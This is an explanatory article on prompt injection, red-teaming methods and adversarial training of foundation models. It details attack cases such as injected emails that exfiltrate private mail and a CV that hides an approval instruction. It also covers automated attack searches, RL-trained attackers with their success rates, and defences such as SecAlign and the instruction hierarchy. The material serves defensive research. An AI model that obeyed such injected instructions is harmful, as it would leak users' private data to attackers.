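# Adversarial training and red-teaming of foundation models against prompts that arrive inside applications

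## What does it mean for a model to resist prompts that arrive inside an application?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, by hand or with software, to find its failures before somebody else does. Adversarial training includes such attacks in a model's training so that the model learns to resist them and still complete its task. AI developers apply both to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, coding assistants and web-browsing agents, because these products read a lot of text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, some of it from people who want the model to misbehave. Developers train models to resist attacks in particular settings, and it is an open question how much of that resistance carries over to a different setting, such as from a chat window to an inbox.

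*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples is GPT-3, a language model that people could apply to a new task by describing the task in ordinary language. A model that takes instructions this way can also follow text written by someone who should not be instructing it.

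### What the model receives

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, sorts the text in an application built on a foundation model into four kinds of message. The application's developer writes the system message, which contains general instructions, limits and a list of tools (functions that the model can ask the application to run). The end user sends user messages. Model outputs include the model's requests to run tools. Tool outputs contain search results, the results of running code, or data from an outside service. The conversation can therefore include text from up to three parties besides the model: the developer, the user, and whoever wrote the material that the tools fetched.

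According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the model receives all of this as a single stream of tokens, or word fragments, with role tags marking where the system's text ends and the user's or a tool's begins. The tags also indicate priority. System text ranks above user text, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions.

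Nothing in how a language model works enforces that rank. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in a December 2025 post (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*) that inside a language model there are no data or instructions, only the next token. A database engine can be built to keep a username separate from a command, but a language model predicts a likely continuation of all the text so far, so a sentence phrased as an order can sway the prediction wherever it appears. Ye and colleagues go further and argue that models tend to infer who wrote a passage from how it sounds, regardless of how it is tagged.

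The application context consists of the product, its instructions, tools and data sources, and the current task. Contexts can differ in surface and channel. The surface is the kind of application, such as chat, coding, web browsing or computer use. The channel is the route by which text enters the application, such as a user message, a retrieved document, a tool output or an image.

### One unread email

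In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind describes attacks on its own Gemini models. In one example, a user regularly asks Gemini to summarise and categorise unread email, and someone who knows this sends the user a message.

The system message has given the model one function that reads mail and another that sends it. When the user makes the usual request, the model calls the reading function. The application runs the call and puts the retrieved messages into the model's context. These include the user's private mail and an email from the attacker, which contains an instruction to forward the private mail to an outside address. The model could plausibly respond with a summary, or with a call to the sending function that has the private mail as its content and the attacker as its recipient. Shi and colleagues assume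 that an external system executes whatever calls the model makes, so if the model writes that second call, the attacker receives the private mail.

A model that handles this properly treats the attacker's message as data. It can summarise the message like any other, and a good summary might well mention that one email asks for private correspondence, but the model must not act on that request.

This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone who never speaks to the assistant hides instructions in third-party content that the model reads while doing a user's task. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override higher-priority instructions from the developer or operator. Wallace and colleagues describe a car-sales bot whose user tells it that it is now a gardening helper. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model give content or help that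 its developer has trained it to refuse, such as a phishing email. It need not contradict anything in the system message.

Researchers differ on whether jailbreaks count as prompt injection. Shi and colleagues classify them as direct prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's report on an automated attacker, treats them as a separate class. The distinction is worth keeping because a model may know whose instructions to follow without knowing which requests to refuse, or the reverse.

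Prompts can also arrive by routes other than email. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) list web pages and social media posts that a search might retrieve, code repositories that a code-completion model might import, and images. They found that Bing Chat, when reading a page in the browser's sidebar, would pick up instructions that the user could not see. They also describe a case that complicates the definitions, in which an attacker inserts a prompt into text on a website and a user copies the text and pastes it into a chatbot. The prompt then arrives in the user's own message although a stranger wrote it, so a model that trusts everything the user sends has no defence against it.

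### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Whether a model resists the malicious email depends a good deal on who wrote it and how much practice they had. Security researchers use a threat model to state what they assume the attacker controls, knows and wants.

In the Gemini report the attacker controls some outside data that the model may retrieve, and does not control the user's request. The attacker may know roughly what the user tends to ask and what kinds of data the model will fetch, but doesn't know the private data itself. While preparing the attack, the attacker has one of two levels of access: "blackbox", which means seeing only the model's final output, or "graybox", which adds something like the probabilities the model assigned to that output. And the attacker wants one specific thing, a function call that carries the private data out. Shi and colleagues write the moment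 of danger as

$$y = M(\mathrm{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv}))$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{user}$ the user's request, $d_{priv}$ the private data, $x_{adv}$ the attacker's text and $y$ what the model produces. A scoring function $\mathcal{A}$ equals 1 if $y$ contains the attacker's target call, with the private data in the right format, and 0 if it does not. The attacker's ideal text is then

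$$x_{adv}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{d_{priv},\, x_{user}}\left[\mathcal{A}(y, d_{priv})\right]$$

The average in that expression makes the problem realistic, because the attacker cannot see the inbox in advance and needs one email that works across many possible inboxes and requests. This is harder than fooling the model once, but an email that succeeds can be sent to many people with little effort. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so in practice an attacker tests emails on invented conversations with invented secrets and keeps the text that works most often.

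OpenAI's *GPT-Red* sets different rules for its attacker, which is itself a language model. The attacker may alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not privileged ones such as the user's file of standing instructions for the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can also try its attack on the target model a limited number of times, sometimes with a full record of what the model did in response. This makes the attack adaptive, meaning that the attacker can revise it to suit the particular model or defence instead of relying on a fixed list of old attacks. Such an attacker has far more information and more attempts than a stranger who sends a single email.

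Readers learn very little from the bare claim that a model "resists prompt injection". An attack success rate, the share of attempts or of scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal, applies only to the threat model and system tested. For example, Shi and colleagues tested the core Gemini model without the safeguards that surround it in Google's products (classifiers, permission checks, requests for confirmation), and they assumed that the model always retrieves the malicious email.

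### Why a well-behaved model can still be hijacked

Good values don't guarantee that a model will refuse to leak somebody's mail. The Gemini report explains why by distinguishing safety from security. In the report, safety concerns whether the model's outputs fit the developer's intended values and avoid harmful content such as hate speech. Security concerns whether the model holds up against deliberate manipulation. The report illustrates the difference with a battery. How often the battery fails dramatically is a matter of safety, and how easily an adversary can make it fail from a distance is a matter of security.

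The distinction is less clear than the battery suggests, since a jailbreak is a deliberate attack on content safety, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the AI safety literature sometimes considers adversaries. But it matters in the email case. Forwarding mail is an ordinary task for an email assistant, and the request contains no slur or weapon recipe, so even a model that had learned to refuse every harmful topic perfectly would have no basis for refusing it. The same words would be a legitimate command if they came from the user, so the only thing wrong with the request is who made it.

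David C gives a similar example from recruitment. A firm asks a model to score CVs against its requirements and approve candidates for interview, and one candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it. He likens the model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable" and that there may never be a complete fix.

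According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks it sees in the real world increasingly resemble social engineering, which means tricking people into doing things they shouldn't. One example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, is an email that reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It includes action items and says the assistant is authorized to collect an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. Such a message contains no telltale phrase for a filter to catch. OpenAI says that detecting the attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

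### Ignore the attack, finish the task

A sensible standard requires the model to ignore the attack and still complete the user's task. The second condition is needed because a model that refused to read any email would be secure against malicious emails but useless. In the inbox example, the private mail stays in the inbox and the user still gets a summary of everything unread.

OpenAI has published versions of this standard over several years. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among system, developer, user and tool text that a model learns to follow when they conflict. The model should follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones, so if a user asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, it should. When instructions clash, the model should ignore the lower-ranking one and carry on, refusing only if it cannot proceed. OpenAI's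 *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes defences that aim to carry out the user's intended task while someone is actively trying to mislead the model. In the training behind *GPT-Red*, a defending model earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Requiring the model to complete the task guards against over-refusal, which means declining or abandoning legitimate requests because they look like attacks.

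Ranking the sources does not settle every case. For tool use, the 2024 paper assumed that any instruction in a web page or tool output should be ignored. That works for summaries. But suppose, as in one of OpenAI's examples, that a user tells an agent to respond to the overnight email. The emails contain many requests, including some the user would want the agent to handle and one meant to trick it into finding bank statements and sending them to an attacker. An agent that ignored every request would fail the user. OpenAI advises giving agents narrower instructions, which is reasonable but moves part of the burden onto the user.

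A model can also meet the standard for the wrong reason. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent might resist a web page that tells it to send off a file of passwords. It might identify the text as coming from a tool and therefore having no authority, in which case the wording shouldn't matter. Or it might match the request to a familiar attack from its training, in which case an attack with new wording or in a new setting may succeed. Both produce the same behaviour on a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely on this kind of matching, and they cite models with near-perfect benchmark scores that human red-teamers and adaptive attacks still broke almost every time. If they are right, there is no particular reason to expect resistance learned in one application to hold in another.

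### Where the terms come from

The underlying weakness is older than chatbots. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change to an image too small for a person to see could make a classifier give an arbitrary wrong answer, and named such images "adversarial examples". Networks trained on different data also misclassified many of them. Training on adversarial examples was an early idea for a defence, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that it was impractical at first because each example took so much computation to find.

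In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, followed an instruction inside it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products the same way, by adding a user's words to a prewritten prompt. He named the flaw "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor's input to a website is run as a database command. He hoped for a similar fix that would keep instructions and data separate, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available. David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection.

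Indirect prompt injection followed in February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues named it and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant and other systems. It let a stranger attack another person's session with a chatbot, whereas most people who had tried prompt injection until then had attacked their own.

Organised red-teaming of language models began at about the same time. In February 2022 Perez, Huang and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one model to write test questions for a DeepMind chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. The simplest version of the method generated half a million questions, which produced 18,444 failures, about 3.7%. Later that year Anthropic's Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, relied on human attackers and released 38,961 of the attacks for others to study. Both teams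 looked mainly for harmful replies, which the Gemini report would class as a safety question, and did not address instructions that a stranger puts in an inbox the model reads.

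## How do red teams find the inputs that make a model fail?

Some red teams are a few experts who write attacks by hand, and others run attacker models that learn from thousands of attempts. More automation allows more attempts but requires a more exact definition of success, because software can improve an attack only if it gets a usable score for the previous one.

### Expert teams

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations, which had covered over 100 products by October 2024. The team first asks what a system can do and where people will use it. It then chooses a harmful outcome worth preventing and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. This takes a lot of time from people who understand both language models and ordinary software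 security.

Many of the successful attacks were simple. In one operation, testers examined a model that accepted both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the testers put the malicious instructions in an image. The training that taught it to refuse typed requests had not fully carried over to images.

Microsoft's red team separates "models" from "systems". A model usually sits behind a cloud endpoint that takes a prompt and returns an answer, while a system connects a model to databases, tools and other software. Models made up 24% of the products tested, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were apps and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%), which are assistants built into other programs.

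Some failures exist only in the whole product. In one operation, testers got an assistant to reveal its internal functions, used an indirect prompt injection to make it write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. Testers working with the model alone would have had no internal functions to find. In another case, a malicious video file could exploit an outdated media library in a video-processing application to reach internal resources, an attack that didn't depend on the AI model.

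Conversely, an attack that works on a bare model may fail against a product that filters its inputs. A success rate measured on the model alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk in the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend attacking the whole system and starting with simple techniques because real attackers do.

Expert exercises cover a limited range of inputs and don't measure how often each one causes a failure. A tester who finds one harmful reply doesn't know how often the same prompt would produce it, because a model's output varies from run to run. Microsoft wrote PyRIT, an open-source framework, partly to send prompts in bulk and estimate such rates. At Google DeepMind, Shi and colleagues found their first successful indirect prompt injections against Gemini by hand, but they could not keep up manually with the model's randomness and the pace of new versions.

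### Public competitions

Competitions with cash prizes attract more human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a red-teaming challenge on Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where participants competed for cash on live leaderboards and the organisers added their submissions to open benchmarks. In one successful attack, a user persuaded an assistant over several turns of conversation to open another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports results for 13 models from a later competition on the platform, which the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored.

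Red-teaming competitions produce a variety of approaches that a small team would struggle to match, but organisers need a platform, a prize fund and a way to score entries quickly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which more than 500 participants attacked published defences. Participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, which uses special tokens to separate trusted from untrusted text, and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it.

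Those counts prove the defences can be broken, but they don't show which defence is stronger, because more people may have attacked one than the other, or attacked it harder. Competitors also look for whatever the scoring rewards, so they probably won't explore kinds of harm that the organisers didn't think to include.

### Prompted language models

Red teams can also have a language model write the attacks, as Perez and colleagues did in 2022. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) explains that many later versions prompt the attacker model with hand-picked examples of successful attacks. This method requires no training and no access to the target's weights, but it does require an attacker model that won't refuse. PyRIT can use uncensored versions of powerful models for this.

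A prompted attacker can go beyond the examples people give it. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that keeps a library of attack methods and proposes new ones. Its success rate was 75% with only human-developed methods in the library and 78% with only methods it had proposed itself. Combining them raised the rate further, though the paper reports it as 82% in one place and 86% in another. The gap between 75% and 78% is too small to show much about which methods are better, but the system clearly didn't depend on the human ones.

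The weak point is often the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. When success means a harmful reply, the judge at this scale is usually another model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges adequate for hate speech or explicit sexual content but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they had to call in specialists. Nasr and colleagues add that attacks can fool a model judge, so an automated attacker may learn to do this without producing a real failure. They checked all their own attacks by hand.

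### Search that learns from feedback

A search method scores each attempt and uses the score to choose the next. Nasr and colleagues describe the common structure as a loop that proposes candidate attacks, scores them, selects the promising ones, updates the method of proposing, and repeats. An attacker's access to the model determines what they can score. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output.

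Gradient methods work very well against image classifiers but less well against language models, where changing one word can shift behaviour unpredictably. GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

Google DeepMind's suite for Gemini has four of these. Two need "graybox" access to the model's output probabilities:

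- In Actor-Critic, one model proposes an injection, the target returns a probability that the attack will succeed, and a critic model suggests how to revise it.
- Beam Search starts from a blunt request and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make the target action more probable. The result often includes a string of gibberish.

The other two are "blackbox":

- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has a model write variations on an attack, discards the poor ones and branches out from the rest.
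- Linear Generation shows a model some earlier successes and asks it to adapt them to new scenarios. It can produce many thousands of varied attacks, which Google DeepMind used mainly as training data.

All four pursue the aim set out in the previous section, a single text that works on many users whose private data the attacker has never seen. To approximate this, Shi and colleagues fix a scenario, such as stealing a passport number through an email function, and write 2,000 synthetic conversations for it. The user's final request is the same in each, but the conversation history and the private number differ. The search draws random batches from a training portion and tries to minimise

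$$\mathcal{L}(x_{adv}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left[\mathcal{A}\left(y^{(i)}, d_{priv}^{(i)}\right) = 0\right]$$

which is the share of $N$ practice conversations in which the attack fails. Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the automatic judge, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Graybox attacks can replace this count with a loss based on probabilities. The random batches matter because an attack tuned to a few conversations might exploit something peculiar to them.

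Judging whether an attack succeeded is much simpler here than in a test for harmful speech. In the email scenario, the judge checks that the model called the sending function, that the recipient is the attacker's address and that the body contains the private data. It ignores the subject line. The attack fails if the model only writes out the call as text.

Shi and colleagues then tested the attacks on 500 unseen conversations per scenario, against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. They report results for the best text from each method, so the figures apply to an attacker who picks a strong email before sending it. The table covers three of the twelve scenarios, which show how much the methods differ. Each cell gives the share of conversations in which the data leaked, with the number of queries used to build the attack in brackets.

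| Scenario | TAP | Actor-Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number, plain-text email | 99.8% (2,700) | 66.2% (540) | 74.8% (12,519) |
| Password reset token, email in JSON | 12.4% (4,320) | 64.0% (270) | 86.4% (12,519) |
| Password reset token, calendar event in JSON | 99.6% (1,080) | 29.2% (270) | 10.0% (250,375) |

JSON is a structured data format, and a reset token is a long string that lets someone change a password. TAP does well in the first row, but in the second it mostly fails while Beam Search mostly succeeds. In the third row, TAP does better than Beam Search. A red team using only one of these methods would have judged one of those last two scenarios fairly safe. In every scenario, at least one method had a success rate above 70%, and Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack at less than $10.

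People still have to decide where to search. A search can find the wording that makes a model leak a passport number through a calendar function, but only after someone has thought to test the calendar. The published scenarios are also mostly text and involve only one extra function call, whereas a real attacker might chain several calls, as Microsoft's testers did by hand.

### Why jailbreak methods adapt poorly to agents

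GCG and TAP both began as jailbreak methods. Many different harmful replies would count as a successful jailbreak, and a reply that starts with "Sure" will usually go on to comply. A search can therefore raise the probability of that first word, or have a judge rate how harmful each reply is and keep the attacks that score higher.

Inputs that hijack an agent are much harder to find, because the model has to call a particular function with the correct recipient and data, and a nearly correct call usually achieves nothing. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) argues that making a model more compliant in general doesn't make it more likely to produce the right call. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a plain injected instruction succeeded in 11.2% of trials, GCG in 23.0% and TAP in 36.6%, so the difficulty is not the same for every method.

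Shi and colleagues tried a judge that rated partial success, but it had trouble ranking the failures. Gemini would often call the email function with the attacker's address but leave the word "PLACEHOLDER" where the private data should have gone. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a near miss worth refining or a dead end. For TAP, they switched to edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's output into the desired call.

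For Actor-Critic, Shi and colleagues used a score equal to the average log-probability of the tokens in the malicious call, minus the same average for a refusal. An average can hide one token that makes the whole call unlikely. If a call is 40 tokens long, and the model gives the first token, which opens the function call, a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.99, the average is about 83% per token. That looks like a near success, but the probability of the whole call is about 0.0007. Adding the log-probabilities instead of averaging them favours short calls. The score also penalises harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks. They tried several variations without practical improvement.

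The results for TAP suggest that the scoring is more of a problem than the search. With edit distance as its score, TAP, which was designed for jailbreaks, succeeded close to 100% of the time in most scenarios. But the target model was undefended, so the search had plenty of successes to build on.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Most search methods revise the text of an attack and leave the model that writes it unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of attack that earned a reward. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the attacker write a group of $K$ attacks for the same situation and compares their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$:

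$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Attacks with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ scored above the group's average, and training makes similar attacks more likely. If every attack in the group fails, all the rewards are zero, so none is above average and the attacker learns nothing.

This happens nearly all the time against a robust target. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure. If each attack succeeds with probability $s$, it is

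$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

With $s$ at one in ten thousand and groups of 16, only about one group in 625 would teach the attacker anything.

Chen and colleagues' method, AutoInject, supplies a reward even when everything fails. It keeps a record of the best attack so far, $x^*$, and asks a second language model whether each new attack $x$ looks more likely to succeed. The second model reasons about the comparison before giving a verdict, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a score between 0 and 1. The full reward is

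$$R = \alpha\, r^{sec} + \beta\, r^{util} + \gamma\, r^{pref}$$

where $r^{sec}$ records whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, $r^{util}$ whether it also finished the user's task, and $r^{pref}$ is the score from the comparison. Two failed attacks can now earn different rewards, so the attacker has something to learn from. The comparison is only a guess by a model that has no inside knowledge of the target, so AutoInject adjusts its weight $\gamma$ during training to keep it from outweighing real successes.

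Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. With up to 260 queries for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of pairings on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano. The best handwritten template succeeded in 23.6% and 1.6%, respectively. An evolutionary search with the same query budget is a fairer comparison, because templates don't get 260 tries. On GPT-5-nano's banking tasks, AutoInject reached 36.6% and the search reached 13.9%, but their results were nearly equal on two small open models.

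The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the comparison score, the attacker's success rate on GPT-5-nano's banking tasks fell from 36.6% to 25.0%. On GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, it fell only from 97.7% to 95.1%. This fits the explanation, because an attacker that often succeeds has less need for a substitute reward.

Some of AutoInject's limits come from its test environment, AgentDojo, which is designed for agents that act at once. Chen and colleagues report that models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification first, which broke the benchmark's procedure. The reward for finishing the user's task also depends on the attacker seeing whether the user got what they wanted, which is possible for a developer testing its own product but usually not for a stranger sending an email.

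Rewards were even scarcer against newer targets. Yin and colleagues used *PISmith*, an earlier method by some of the same authors, to train a small attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, but the attacker never succeeded. RL-Hammer, which trains against a weak and a strong target together, also scored zero. *PISmith* (2026) had already criticised that approach for raising the cost of training without solving the underlying problem.

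Yin and colleagues trained one attacker against a series of targets, each harder than the last. The order matters because the attacker must succeed at least occasionally against the next target before training on it begins. Starting with GPT-4o-mini did not help. The attacker beat that model easily, but after further training against Luna, it broke Luna in only 1.4% of test cases with ten attempts each. Starting with GPT-5-nano instead raised that figure to 87.5%. A third stage, against Terra, produced an attacker that broke Terra in 45.0% of cases with ten attempts and 18.3% with one. Skipping the Luna stage reduced the ten-attempt figure for Terra to 1.6%.

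The resulting attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. With ten attempts, it succeeded in 21.8% of cases on Gemini-3.6-flash, 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna and 95.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731. But it had trained only on tasks involving GitHub, the code-hosting service, and against Terra its ten-attempt success rate fell from 58.3% on those tasks to 31.7% on shopping tasks. A low success rate in an unfamiliar application may therefore reflect either the model's robustness or the attacker's lack of training there.

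How well a trained attacker works also depends on how well its developers can check whether its attacks succeed. OpenAI's GPT-Red trains an attacker and defenders together in environments where, according to Wallace and colleagues, programs check which side won. Success is harder to check when an attacker can pursue a wider range of goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that accepts any harmful goal stated in ordinary language, with success measured by model judges and automated detectors. The paper says human evaluation would have been preferable. It also covers only three target models and does not specifically train or test attacks in languages other than English.

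### People compared with software

Direct comparisons of human and automated red-teaming appear to conflict. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded 69% of the time and their human competitors 100% on a selected set of scenarios and defences. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts on the same challenges and found that automation had a higher success rate on most of them. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning or a new approach.

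Both results can be true because they measure different things. In Nasr and colleagues' 100% figure, a scenario counts as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it, while the other study compares the success rates of the two approaches. A typical manual attempt may well do worse than a script even though hundreds of people together find nearly all the weaknesses. For a developer worried about a determined attacker, the crowd's collective figure is probably more relevant, though it is also much more expensive to obtain.

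People and software also find different failures. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that human testers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs, and people are unlikely to type the gibberish that Beam Search produces. But Microsoft's testers combined weaknesses in several parts of a product, which none of the automated methods above tries to do. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to keep using human red-teamers and to give them full details of the defences they attack.

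Their comparison dates from 2025, before Chen's and Yin's teams trained their attackers. Neither team had people attack the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether a crowd would still beat the best software against current models.

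## How does training on attacks change what a model does?

Developers can train a model on the attacks that red teams find. They put an attack into an input, decide what a good response would be, and adjust the model's weights to make that response more likely. How well this works depends on how strong the attacks are and on what the model learns about how it should and shouldn't respond to them.

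### The minimax objective

Adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers, and researchers still write its aim as they did there:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},\,y)}\left[\max_{x \in C(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\hat{x}$ is an ordinary input and $y$ is the right output. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The set $C(\hat{x})$ contains every altered version of the input that the attacker may use. For a photograph, this might be every image whose pixels differ slightly from the original. For the inbox in the Gemini example, it would be every version of the inbox to which the attacker has added one email, whatever its wording. The inner maximum picks the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training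 examples.

Gradients find near-worst-case attacks fairly quickly for images, but much more slowly for text. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG, a gradient-based attack, takes more than 30 minutes per example. At that rate, attacking 10,000 training examples once would take at least 5,000 hours of compute time. Classical adversarial training repeats the attack at every step, because an attack found for earlier weights may not be the worst one for the current weights.

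Developers therefore substitute an attack $\mathcal{A}$ that they can afford. Since $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})$ is only one member of the allowed set,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x \in C(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)$$

and the loss that training reduces is only a lower bound on the loss that matters. Training can bring it almost to zero while the model still fails against attacks that $\mathcal{A}$ never produces.

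### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest method trains the model on attacked inputs paired with the responses it should give. *StruQ* (2024) does this with an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, in which each example has a prompt, usually some data, and a good response. Half of the examples stay unchanged. In a quarter, StruQ appends the instruction from another random example to the data. In the last quarter, it also puts a fake response and fake separators before the added instruction, so that the original task looks finished and a new one seems to have begun. The target response always answers the original prompt. StruQ also marks the prompt and the data with reserved tokens and strips any copies of those tokens from the data itself, so that an attacker cannot forge the real boundary.

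The injected instructions are harmless requests from the same dataset, so a model cannot learn to spot them by their content. It can recognize them only by their position in the data, as with the malicious email.

StruQ trains a model to minimise $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, where $y_w$ is the desired response to the attacked input $x$. In *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues argue that this objective is too weak for a language model. A classifier choosing between "cat" and "dog" can only make one more likely by making the other less likely. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ possible replies of just 20 tokens, and raising the probability of one barely lowers the probability of any other, including the one the attacker wants. In their tests on two chat models, StruQ stopped the handwritten attacks, but the strongest optimised attack still succeeded on 27% of test inputs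 with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45% with Llama3-8B-Instruct.

### Preference optimisation

SecAlign also shows the model the bad response. In the paper's example, the application's instruction asks for a Python function for the provided task, and the data describes the task, determining whether a number is prime. SecAlign picks a second example at random, a question about whether dinosaurs exist, and pastes that question after the data. The preferred response $y_w$ is the prime-number function. The rejected response $y_l$ is "No, dinosaurs are extinct", which the dataset already contains as the correct answer to the second example. Nobody has to write an attack or label a response by hand.

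The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers otherwise use to teach models what people prefer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and SecAlign sets $\beta$ to 0.1.

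At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the prime-number function by 5 and lowers that of the dinosaur answer by 25, the expression in brackets becomes $0.1 \times (5 + 25) = 3$, and the loss falls to about 0.05. The loss would fall by the same amount if the function's log-probability dropped by 5 and the dinosaur answer's by 35, because it depends only on the gap between the two changes. The loss therefore doesn't by itself prevent the good answer from becoming less likely. In a test on Llama-7B, however, SecAlign lowered the average log-probability of the rejected responses to −300, compared with −140 for StruQ, without affecting that of the desired ones.

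With SecAlign, the strongest attack succeeded on 1% and 8% of inputs on the same two chat models, down from 89% and 97% with no defence. The test used 208 inputs, and the attacker had full access to the weights and only needed the reply to begin with a particular word. The result was surprisingly good because SecAlign had trained on attacks no more sophisticated than pasted questions and fake responses, but it did not fully hold up in later tests.

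### Reinforcement learning and the instruction hierarchy

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO need written responses to learn from, while reinforcement learning needs only an input that contains an attack and a way to score what the model does. A developer can therefore reward the model for finishing its original task in any acceptable way.

OpenAI has used this approach to train models on the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a rule about sets of responses. Start with $\mathcal{B}_0$, all possible responses, and go through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that would satisfy role $i$, then

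$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in Spanish, and a tool output contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The first two instructions are compatible, so the model follows both and answers in Spanish without revealing the PIN. It ignores the instruction in the tool output because that instruction conflicts with the system message.

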